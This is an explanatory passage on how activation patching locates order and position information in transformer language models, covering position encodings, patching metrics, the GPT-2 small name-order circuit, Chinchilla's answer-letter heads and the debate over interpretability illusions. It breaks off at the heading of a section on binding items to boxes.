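# How activation patching locates order and spatial layout inside transformer language models

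## How transformers register order and how activation patching tests it

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. Given a text, it computes how likely each entry in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. This depends on how the words are arranged as well as which words appear. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but mean different things, and a model can answer "What is in Box B?" only if it has linked each box with the right content.

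Activation patching is a method for finding where a transformer represents information about order. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy an internal state from one run into the other, and check how the answer changes. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain what a network does from its internal computations. It is also known as interchange intervention, causal tracing or causal mediation analysis.

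### From tokens to an answer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and assigns each one a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this passage as a residual stream: every token has a running vector, and each layer adds something to it. Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block processes what the token already holds. With $x_i^{l}$ for the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$, one layer computes

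$$x_i^{mid} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \mathrm{Attn}^{h}(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{mid} + \mathrm{FFN}(x_i^{mid}).$$

Each layer adds to a token's vector instead of overwriting it, so the vector at a given depth is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the layers have added so far. This makes the vector convenient to copy.

Attention is the only route from one token to another. Each head multiplies a token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ yield a score, their dot product, and the head turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

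$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_k/\sqrt{d})}.$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vector. The head then multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds up the results, and writes the sum into the stream of token $i$. Loosely, the query describes the information relevant to a token, the key describes the information another token holds, and the value is the information that passes between them.

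The sum runs only over $k \le i$. This restriction, called the causal mask, means that a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. In "Box A holds an apple", no information about the apple can reach the tokens "Box A", so any link between the two has to form at "apple" or later. Only the last token can draw on the whole prompt, and the answer comes from its stream. The model multiplies the final vector in that stream by an output matrix, which gives every vocabulary entry a raw score called a logit, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

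### How order gets in

Attention computes a weighted sum, which stays the same when its terms are reordered, so a transformer needs a mask or position information to register order. Lin and Barcelo (2025) state in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* that if a transformer with neither accepts a string, it must accept every reordering of that string.

Some information about order comes from the causal mask. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives the example of "ate", which can draw on "man" in "man ate dog" and on "dog" in "dog ate man", so its vector differs between the two. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that this is why a model with no position encoding can learn order-sensitive tasks if it has a causal mask, but not if it lacks one. The information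 from the mask is crude, though. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports training models with a mask and no encoding on sequences whose position bias lay either at the beginning or at the end. The models learned only the bias at the beginning, so the mask's effect looks more like a tilt towards early tokens than a usable count of positions.

Early GPT models added a learned position vector to each token's vector before the first layer. Each position has its own vector, so "apple" as token 5 enters the network with different numbers from "apple" as token 12.

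Most later models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which leaves the residual stream alone and acts inside attention. It takes the coordinates of each query and key in pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token position. Some pairs turn fast and others slowly. Write $R_i$ for the rotation at position $i$. A query $q$ at position $i$ and a key $k$ at position $j$ then get the score

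$$(R_i\,q)\cdot(R_j\,k) = q\cdot(R_{j-i}\,k).$$

The attention score depends on positions $i$ and $j$ only through the offset $j-i$. Tokens at positions 5 and 3 therefore produce the same score as tokens at positions 105 and 103 if their queries and keys are the same.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, show that RoPE models still have access to absolute position. They fitted the attention scores of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with one free parameter for every offset, then measured how much extra variance absolute position explained. The effect was modest (at most 0.05 to 0.24 for a single head, depending on the model) but statistically solid. One source is the causal mask, which gives the attention denominator $i+1$ terms for the token at position $i$, counting from zero, so the denominator grows with position.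 The other is the residual stream, where the first token leaves a signature that later heads pick up. Among the first five tokens, the mask accounted for 80% of the effect in Qwen, 62% in Llama and 49% in Mistral. Little of the effect remained after roughly the first 25 tokens.

The newest designs are moving away from full rotation. Google's Gemma 4, according to *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), applies RoPE to only part of each attention head and in effect keeps the faster rotations. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (2026) interleaves global attention layers that have no position encoding with layers that mix information more locally. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* why such a hybrid still registers distance. Suppose a local layer averages over a window of 64 tokens. Its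 outputs at neighbouring tokens share 63 of 64 terms, its outputs two tokens apart share 62, and so on until the windows no longer overlap. Nearby tokens therefore end up with similar vectors, and a later head can use that similarity as a measure of closeness. A layer that averages over the entire text so far gives no such gradient, because around token 1000 even outputs ten tokens apart share 99% of their terms. In hybrid models with up to about 350 million parameters, Dawes and colleagues found the predicted decline with distance in both the residual stream and the attention scores, and it grew stronger with training. The choice of encoding can also affect how well a model retrieves items from long lists.

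### Three senses of "where"

All of these devices supply token positions or the distances between them. If each word and punctuation mark is one token, "coat" has token position 16 in the sentence "The apple is in Box A, the bean is in Box B, the coat is in Box C."

The coat is the third item in a box, so its ordinal position is third. If it is described as "the old and rather dusty coat" instead, its token position becomes 20 but its ordinal position doesn't change.

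Spatial location also differs from order of mention. "The cup is to the left of the plate" and "The plate is to the right of the cup" mention the two objects in opposite orders, but both place the cup on the left. Position encodings don't directly provide ordinal position or spatial location. A model that uses either has to compute it from the text, and its hidden states should contain a trace of the result.

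### Copying a state from one run into another

In this report, the original run is the one whose answer the experimenter observes, and the counterfactual run is the one that supplies the copied state. (Other papers use the pairs clean and corrupt, target and source, or base and donor.) The following recipe is close to the one in Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

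1. Choose two prompts that differ in the property of interest and, ideally, in nothing else. Equal length in tokens makes it clear which state corresponds to which.
2. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save its hidden states.
3. Run the model on the original prompt and record the answer.
4. Run the original prompt again. At one chosen layer and token, replace the hidden state with the saved one, and let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
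5. Compare the two answers to the original prompt.
6. Repeat for other layers, other tokens and many prompt pairs.

In symbols, if $f$ is the model, $x$ the original prompt, $x'$ the counterfactual prompt and $h$ the chosen state, the patched output is

$$\hat{y} = f\big(x;\; h(x) \leftarrow h(x')\big).$$

What $h$ stands for decides how fine the cut is. When it is a full residual-stream vector, the patch moves everything that the model has written at that token up to that layer. When it is the output of one attention head, only one term of the sum changes,

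$$x_i^{mid} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{g \ne h} \mathrm{Attn}^{g}(x) + \mathrm{Attn}^{h}(x'),$$

and the contributions of the other heads in that layer stay as they were. A still finer variant, path patching, lets the replaced output reach only one chosen component further on.

A subspace patch cuts the vector in another way. It replaces the part that lies along a few chosen directions and keeps the rest. With those directions as the orthonormal rows of a matrix $U$, and hidden states written as row vectors, Ferrando and colleagues give the new state as

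$$\tilde{h} = h(x) - h(x)\,U^{\top}U + h(x')\,U^{\top}U .$$

For example, if the original state is (3, 1), the counterfactual state is (5, 9), and the chosen direction is the first axis, then the patched state is (5, 1). In a real model, the useful directions rarely line up with single coordinates, so researchers use gradient descent to find directions along which patching changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. This search can succeed by finding a direction that the model does not normally use.

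### Putting a number on the change

The most common measure is the logit difference, the logit of one answer minus the logit of a rival. Its exponential is the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so a difference of 4 means the first answer is $e^4$, or about 55, times as probable as the second, and a difference of –2 means the second is about seven times as probable as the first.

Raw differences vary from prompt to prompt, so experimenters rescale them. Many studies patch in the reverse direction from the recipe above: they restore states from the original run into the counterfactual run and ask how much of the original answer comes back. The patched and observed run is then the counterfactual one, and normalised recovery is

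$$R = \frac{LD_{patched} - LD_{counterfactual}}{LD_{original} - LD_{counterfactual}}.$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the original run and –2 in the counterfactual run, and restoring one original state raises the counterfactual value to 2.5. Then $R = (2.5+2)/(4+2) = 4.5/6 = 0.75$, so the patch has closed three quarters of the gap. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) uses the same formula with log-probabilities of whole answers in place of single logits, which matters when an answer is a number several tokens long. $R$ can be above 1 if a patch overshoots the original value, or below 0 if it pushes the logit difference the wrong way.

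A patching result has to be reported with its direction, meaning which run supplied the state and which received it, because the same numbers mean something different when the direction is reversed. *Test, then Route* (2026) measures how far a patch moves a run towards the run that supplied the state. If the original run scored 4, the counterfactual run scored −2, and a state from the counterfactual run lowered the original run's score to 2.5, that measure would give (2.5 − 4)/(−2 − 4), or 0.25.

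Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of patched runs that produce the output a hypothesis predicts. If 87 of 100 patched prompts yield the predicted word, IIA is 0.87. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the probability of the predicted word. If the predicted word ranks first with a probability of 0.4, it counts as 1 in the first version and 0.4 in the second.

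### One patch, three possible answers

With these tools an experimenter can ask what the last token carries at each layer. Take this pair of prompts:

- Original: "The apple is in Box A, the bean is in Box B, the coat is in Box C. Box A contains the". The correct answer is "apple".
- Counterfactual: "The drum is in Box D, the fan is in Box E, the map is in Box F. Box F contains the". The correct answer is "map".

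The experimenter copies the full vector of the last token, "the", from the counterfactual run into the original run at one layer, then checks which word the model predicts next.

If the model still answers "apple", the last token at that layer did not yet hold any information about the queried box that later layers use.

If the model answers "map", the copied vector must have carried the answer itself, because that word does not occur in the original prompt. The model had therefore already looked up the content of Box F by that layer.

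The answer "coat" must combine information from both runs. The patched vector can't have supplied the word itself, because the counterfactual prompt doesn't mention a coat, and "coat" doesn't answer the original question, which is about Box A. The vector supplied "the third one" from the counterfactual run, while the original run's earlier tokens, which the patch left unchanged, supplied the content of the third box. The last token therefore carried an ordinal position, which the layers after the patch used to retrieve a word.

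Moving the patch from the first layer to the last should then produce "apple", "coat" and "map" in that order, as the model first identifies which item to retrieve and then retrieves it. Cui and colleagues saw this sequence in the language-model part of Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, using three coloured squares instead of the boxes. Patches at layers up to 19 changed nothing, those at layers 20 to 22 transferred the ordinal position, and those from layer 23 on transferred the colour itself.

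The design cannot distinguish whether the vector carries "third", "token 16" or "last". Both prompts have the same wording and length, so the third item sits at the same token position in each. It is also the last item, so the result would be "coat" in all three cases. The prompts are about 25 tokens long, the range in which Ruscio and colleagues found absolute position most visible. Adding a few filler words to one prompt would separate "third" from "token 16", and adding a fourth box would separate "third" from "last".

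Using all-new items creates another gap. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) note in *Mixing Mechanisms* that a pointer to a particular word fails when the prompt that receives it lacks that word. If the last token carried "find Box F", the original prompt would have no Box F to find, and the experiment would miss a mechanism that the model may well use. Their own prompts contain the same names and foods in different pairings, so that an ordinal position, a name taken from the question and a pointer to the answer each lead to a different food. However, a pointer to the answer and the answer itself now predict the same word, so telling them apart takes a further experiment.

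### Probes and patches

An older way to look for information in hidden states is the linear probe, a classifier $\hat{y} = Wh + b$ that researchers train to predict a property from a state $h$. To look for ordinal position, they would collect states from many prompts, label each state first, second or third, train the probe on them, and test it on new prompts.

A good probe score shows that the information is present, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that it does not show that the model uses it. In the box example, a probe might still decode "third" from the last token in a late layer, after the model has retrieved the word and the ordinal position no longer matters. A patch at that layer would yield "map". The probe may also have learned the task on its own, so careful studies compare it with a probe trained on random labels.

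It is just as easy to read too much into a probe's failure. Dawes and colleagues describe an earlier study in which probes recovered absolute position from models with global attention and no positional encoding, but not from hybrids with local layers. The hybrids still hold information about relative position, which the probes weren't trained to find.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in an internal state, because it changes that state and measures the effect on the output. But a full vector carries everything that differs between the two runs, so an effect shows only that something in the vector mattered. The experimenter has to choose prompts that narrow down what it was.

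### How prompts and metrics change the result

Patching can only detect what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the correct answer is "Mary", the second name. If the counterfactual is "John and Mary … Mary", the answer becomes "John", the first name, so both its identity and its position change. If the counterfactual is "Mary and John … Mary", the answer is also "John", but it is still the second name. Patching between this prompt and the original cannot show where the model stores the answer's position, because that position is the same in both runs. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) treats the counterfactual prompt as the definition of the task, and so runs its multiple-choice experiments twice, once changing the symbol of the correct option and once changing its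 content.

The choice of counterfactual can greatly affect which attention heads patching finds. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched heads in GPT-2 small on John-and-Mary sentences. Three heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. Patching found at most one of them when the counterfactual changed the second "John", but almost every variant of the method found all three when the counterfactual changed the first two names instead.

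Zhang and Nanda also compared two ways of making the counterfactual: replacing a name with another name, and adding random noise to its vector. On normal prompts, the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Under noise, their attention was split, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other, a pattern that neither ordinary prompt produces. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers brought back the full logit difference after a name swap (a recovery of 1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49). On factual questions put to the larger GPT-2 XL, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swaps did. They recommend swaps because the swapped prompt is still the kind of text the model was trained on.

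The choice of metric affects which components patching can detect. One head in GPT-2 small reduces the model's preference for the correct name. In the counterfactual run, that name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03, and the head's effect of –0.022 was indistinguishable from noise. The logit difference has no lower bound, and it revealed the effect. Accuracy can also hide effects because it changes only when the top answer does, however far a patch moves the scores. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

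However, the difference between two answers' scores can mislead. A patch that simply damages the model flattens all the scores, including the wrong answer's, and this can look like recovery. *Test, then Route* guards against this by counting a changed answer only when the two candidates together keep at least 0.30 of the probability. For the boxes, a difference between "apple" and "map" would also leave out "coat", so all three words need a score.

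Researchers also often patch several adjacent layers at once, which inflates peaks. Zhang and Nanda found that the joint effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects in their main comparison, so a sharp peak from a window of layers is weak evidence about any one layer.

### When nothing changes

If patching leaves the output unchanged, the model may have encoded the relevant information elsewhere, or it may have encoded it at the patched location while a second copy reached the output by another route. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, gives only the first explanation.

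Suppose two heads both write "first" to the last token and either one is enough. Replacing one head's output with its counterfactual value leaves the answer at "apple", because the other head still supplies "first", so each head seems to have no effect when tested alone. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate and point out that patching in the reverse direction detects both heads, because restoring either one's original output in the counterfactual run brings back the original answer. When a model needs both heads together, as in an AND gate, replacing either one's output in the original run has an effect, but restoring only one in the counterfactual run has none.

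This kind of redundancy is well documented. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that when the main name movers in GPT-2 small are removed, the contribution of a set of backup heads roughly triples, from 0.57 to 1.68, and the margin of the right name over the wrong one falls only from 2.57 to 2.29. Judged by that drop of about a tenth, the main heads would seem minor. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that for most of the facts they tested in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, at least one alternative set of layers could also retrieve the fact, typically a deeper and longer set than the usual one.

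It is disputed whether "backup" is the right word. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the strength of an upstream signal in steps instead of deleting it. The response of a true backup component should stay flat at first, then rise once the signal is weak enough. Instead, 68 of 81 downstream directions responded in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it even in the undisturbed model. On this account, part of the apparent repair occurs because components that normally oppose the signal oppose it less when it is weaker. The main evidence comes from true-or-false judgements, though seven of ten heads in the John-and-Mary task behaved the same way. Under both accounts, single-component patches understate what a component does.

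Copying the last token's full vector solves part of the problem, because it replaces the contributions of all heads up to that layer together. But later heads can still read the unpatched tokens of the original question, "Box A", and write the original information back in. So if the model answers "apple" after a patch in an early layer, the last token may already have held the ordinal position. To test that, the experimenter has to patch the question tokens as well, or block the later heads from reading them.

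## The order of two names and of four answer options

The John-and-Mary sentences come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The paper tries to explain how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. A model can solve the task by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. That percentage is based only on the two names' scores. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the task as a ready-made test case, reports an accuracy of about 80%.

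### Tracing the answer backwards

Wang and colleagues started at the output and used path patching to find the heads that affect it directly. Their counterfactual prompts kept the rest of the wording but used three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero) had the largest helpful effect. These heads, called name movers, copy whichever name they attend to, so the choice between the two names has to come from the query at the last token.

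Using path patching into the name movers' queries, Wang and colleagues found four heads in layers 7 and 8. At the last token, these heads attend mostly to the second "John" and write a signal that lowers the name movers' attention to the first "John". Wang and colleagues named them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the second clause. When the researchers replaced the signal from these four heads to the name movers, the name movers' attention shifted back towards "John".

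One step earlier in the circuit, several heads at the second "John" detect the repetition. Some attend to the first "John" and others to the word after it. Heads cannot detect the repetition at the first "John" because the causal mask blocks attention to later words. The full circuit has 26 heads.

### A name to avoid or a place to avoid

The S-inhibition heads could be writing "avoid John", which Wang and colleagues call a token signal, or "avoid the second name", which they call a position signal. In an ordinary sentence both lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers built counterfactual sentences like these:

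- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" repeats the same name, but that name now comes first.
- "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Paul gave a drink to" keeps the repeated name in second place, but "Paul" has no meaning in the original sentence.
- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" changes both the name and the place.

The researchers copied the outputs of the four heads from each counterfactual run into the original run, then measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

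| Name to avoid in the copied outputs | Same place as in the original | Other place |
|---|---|---|
| Same name (John) | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Other name (Mary) | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Changing the place lowered the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9, whatever the name. Changing the name from John to Mary lowered it by only about 2. With the right name and the wrong place, the model preferred "John". Wang and colleagues summarise the six values as

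$$LD \approx 2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok},$$

where each $S$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $S_{tok}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. The mean error is 7% of the unpatched logit difference. So GPT-2 small uses both signals, and place counts for more than twice as much as name.

The position signal comes from the heads at the second "John". Patching those heads with activations from sentences with a different order lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When the activations came from sentences with different names in the same places, the figure was less than 8%.

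To find out what kind of position the signal encodes, Wang and colleagues also copied outputs from sentences with a longer opening, which moved every name to a later token position but kept the two Johns equally far apart. The logit difference hardly changed (3.56 before, 3.57 after), so the signal isn't absolute token position. They suspected that it is mostly the distance between the two Johns. Their templates can't separate this distance from ordinal position, because the first two names always appear as "Mary and John", two tokens apart. The first name is therefore always two tokens further back than the second. Adding filler words between the names would separate the two explanations.

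Summaries of the circuit can easily leave out the position signal. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an overview by GPT-5 in which the S-inhibition heads identify the subject's name and suppress its logit, with no mention of position.

If the model works by detecting repetition, as the circuit suggests, repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should cause more errors. This prediction held up when Wang and colleagues put an extra sentence about Mary's good day between the two clauses. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence and 0.4% when that sentence mentioned John instead.

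The explanation also has gaps. The 26 heads alone reproduce 87% of the model's logit difference, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 logits. Wang and colleagues also left the feed-forward blocks unexplained. Removing any one block after the first did little harm, but removing all the later blocks together destroyed the model's ability to do the task.

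### Picking the right letter in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether the methods used on GPT-2 small would also work on Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many. They gave Chinchilla exam questions with four options labelled (A) to (D), and studied how it gets from knowing which option is correct to producing that option's letter.

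Choosing the letter of the correct answer is a separate skill from recognizing the answer's text. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 32% when the researchers compared its probabilities for the option texts, but 26% on the letters, where guessing gives 25%. The large model scored 65% on texts and 68% on letters.

Together, 32 heads and 13 feed-forward blocks account for 80% of the positive direct effects on the right letter. Copying all 45 components from a counterfactual run into the original run moved most of the model's preference to the counterfactual answer. Some of the heads, called "correct letter" heads, attend from the last token to the right letter and copy it.

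Each letter comes before its option text, so the causal mask stops information in the text of option B from reaching the token "B". That token could still contain information about whether option A was right, and Lieberum and colleagues think one head may use clues of this kind. They propose a two-step process for the correct letter heads in general. First, a head in layer 24 attends to the text of the right option and brings information about it to the last token. The correct letter heads then use this information to form a query that matches the right label. The query and the label's key must therefore share a feature, which could be either the letter itself or its place in the list.

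The researchers subtracted the average query and key and found that three directions accounted for about 65 to 80% of the remaining variation. Patching attention computed from these three directions alone worked as well as patching the full version. The keys fell into four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and each query pointed roughly towards the cluster of the right label.

The number three is less informative than it looks. Any four points span at most three dimensions once their mean is subtracted, so four letter codes would fit this space as well as four ordinal positions. Only changing the labels can separate the two, and here the results were mixed:

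- Replacing line breaks with other separators, or dropping the introductory sentence, made no significant difference.
- With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the three directions recovered only a third to a half of the loss, the negative log-probability of the right letter.
- With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task badly even without patching, and the correct letter heads paid the labels almost no attention. This tells us little about how it represents order.

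When random letters replaced A, B, C and D, the keys and queries still pointed in roughly the usual directions but were shorter. That suggests the model combines a general "Nth item in an enumeration" feature with something specific to A, B, C and D. Such a combination would be less general than an ordering ID, which would mark an item's position whatever the item was.

Lieberum and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the heads use token positions instead. Although their prompts varied in length, patching between them still worked, and the keys still formed tight clusters. The clusters are better evidence because the keys and the query in the patching test both came from the same counterfactual prompt, so they would have matched under a token-position code too.

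### The wrong layer passes the test

Chinchilla's three directions came from variation in the keys and queries. Distributed alignment search, a method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, instead uses gradient descent to search for a direction that changes the answer. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) used this method to look for name order in GPT-2 small and found that it can find such a direction in a place where the model does not appear to keep that information.

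Makelov and colleagues searched at the last token in layer 8, after the S-inhibition heads and before the name movers. They ran one search in the residual stream and another in the hidden activations of the feed-forward block, which had no significant role in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The two runs in each patch differed only in the order of the first two names. They measured how much of the logit difference each patch removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit.

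| What they patched in layer 8 | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part the block's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

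Patching one direction in the feed-forward block removed nearly half the logit difference, even though patching the entire block, including that direction, slightly strengthened the right answer.

A hypothetical hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 1 if Mary comes first and −1 if John does, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 in every normal run, but later layers would make "John" a more likely answer if it became negative. The original state is (1, 0) and the counterfactual state is (−1, 0). Copying the counterfactual state into the original run, whole or one coordinate at a time, doesn't change the answer because the second coordinate stays 0.

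Now patch along the diagonal, the unit vector $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The original state has a component of $1/\sqrt{2}$ along it and the counterfactual state has $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the patched state is

$$(1,0) + \left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (1,0)-(1,1) = (0,-1).$$

The second coordinate is now −1, a value that neither run produced, and the answer changes. The first coordinate, which Makelov and colleagues call causally disconnected, differs between the prompts, while the second, which they call dormant, affects the answer. A search that rewards only a changed answer will readily combine the two.

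Feed-forward blocks have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, a block has 3,072 hidden activations, which an output matrix reduces to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on later computation. Name order enters the block from the residual stream and affects the activations in those dimensions. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned direction that lay in them, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%.

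The researchers tested the direction on new names, objects and sentence templates, so overfitting doesn't explain the result. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions in most feed-forward blocks that sit between two components exchanging information through the residual stream. Such directions also exist in GPT-2 XL, where patching one could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome".

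### A direction that stands up better

Patching the residual stream worked much better. All the last token's information leaving layer 8 passes through it, so the name-order signal cannot bypass the patch. Removing the part of the learned direction that does not affect the name movers' queries made little difference (140.7% against 127.5%).

Makelov and colleagues also found a similar direction without searching for one that changed the answer. They calculated which small change to the residual stream would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the learned one, compared with a typical value of about 0.03 for two random directions. Patching along it removed 111.5% of the logit difference. The S-inhibition heads write to the learned direction, as expected from the circuit.

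*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching even this validated direction has a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream. So when patching a part has a larger effect than patching the whole, it may be a sign of an illusion but doesn't prove there is one.

### Is it an illusion?

Geiger and other developers of the search method objected to the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), they argue that hidden states normally vary in directions that don't affect later layers, so a good direction can fail the test of removing the part that has no effect.

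Wu and colleagues use a three-unit network built by Makelov and colleagues. An input $x$ produces the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals $x$. The third unit carries the signal. If the original input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 5, patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the diagonal of the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), which also produces 5. But when Wu and colleagues removed the part of the third unit's direction that the output ignores, the patch gave only 1.8, so this test makes the direction that carries the signal look illusory.

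However, that result depends on the length of the remaining vector. Wu and colleagues left it shorter than one, but patching along its direction requires a unit vector. They expected rescaling to make the problem worse, but it gives a hidden state of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5 again. Because only one hidden direction affects the output of a single-output network, the diagonal direction also passes the rescaled test, and the toy network can't settle the argument either way.

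Their objection about measurement is stronger. The suspicious direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference but flipped only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a circuit often spreads a signal over several components, and that three components with this effect would change the answer. With an average logit difference of about 3.5, the patch cuts the odds in favour of the right name from roughly 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, a real drop in confidence even though the top answer usually stays the same.

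The two groups largely agree on where GPT-2 small keeps name order. Wu and colleagues got an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the feed-forward block. No single head in layer 8 gave an IIA above 0%, though a head with an IIA of zero can still be relevant. The two S-inhibition heads in that layer reached less than 20% together. These results suggest that the position signal is spread over more heads than Wang and colleagues named.

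Researchers still disagree about how to describe the direction in the feed-forward block. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as a discovery about distributed representations. Makelov and colleagues concede that the block could contain two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel, and that patching only one would reveal its effect. They think this is unlikely, and the random-weight result is a good reason to agree. If a search finds name order in a block with random weights, finding it in the trained block is poor evidence that training put it there.

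### When the search is too flexible

All these searches are limited to linear directions. A model might store name order nonlinearly, in which case a more flexible search could find what a linear one misses. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows the drawback of this flexibility.

They describe a patch in three steps: transform the hidden state with a reversible function, swap some of the resulting coordinates with those from a counterfactual run, and transform the state back. If the function is a rotation, this is ordinary subspace patching. If it can be any reversible function, they prove that almost any algorithm can be matched perfectly to almost any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that different inputs leave different hidden states and that, for every possible output, each layer has some hidden state that produces it.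 Roughly speaking, a sufficiently complicated function can identify both inputs from their states, compute the answer that the algorithm requires, and return a state that produces it, so the experimenter credits the network with a computation that the function performs.

The experiments used the task with two names and Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the giver in the second clause was the first or second name. With a flexible function, this algorithm reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear functions, IIA in the 410-million-parameter model instead rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, which began to appear around training step 3,000.

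Testing on names that weren't used in training also helped, because the flexible function failed to generalise to them and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect function exists, but not that training will find one that works on new examples.

Sutter and colleagues know of no principled middle ground between a linear search, which may miss information, and an unrestricted one, which can find structure that isn't there. In practice, the linear assumption had a reasonable record at the time. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model having a non-linear representation of a variable that affects its output.

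Even linear searches can find false features, however. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that distinguishes "man" from "woman" in one direction and chooses between "is" and "are" in another. A linear function can tie the two together, so that swapping the subject's gender appears to change the verb from singular to plural, though the model follows no such rule. The model normally uses the direction that controls the verb, unlike Makelov and colleagues' dormant direction. The paper reports such false features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, found with linear functions only slightly more flexible than rotations.

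A high IIA from a learned direction alone is therefore weak support for a claim about order. The name-order direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream is better supported, because Makelov and colleagues derived nearly the same direction from the name movers' attention, without optimising for a changed answer.

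## Which item is in which box

After reading "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", a model has to link Box Z with the coffee, not the stone, to complete "Box Z contains the". Papers on the subject call this kind of link a binding, the box an entity, and its content an attribute.

GPT-2 small could solve the John-and-Mary task by avoiding the name that occurred twice. That shortcut fails here because every object occurs only once. The model has to link each object to its box while it processes the list, and keep those links available for the question.

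### A shared tag for each pair

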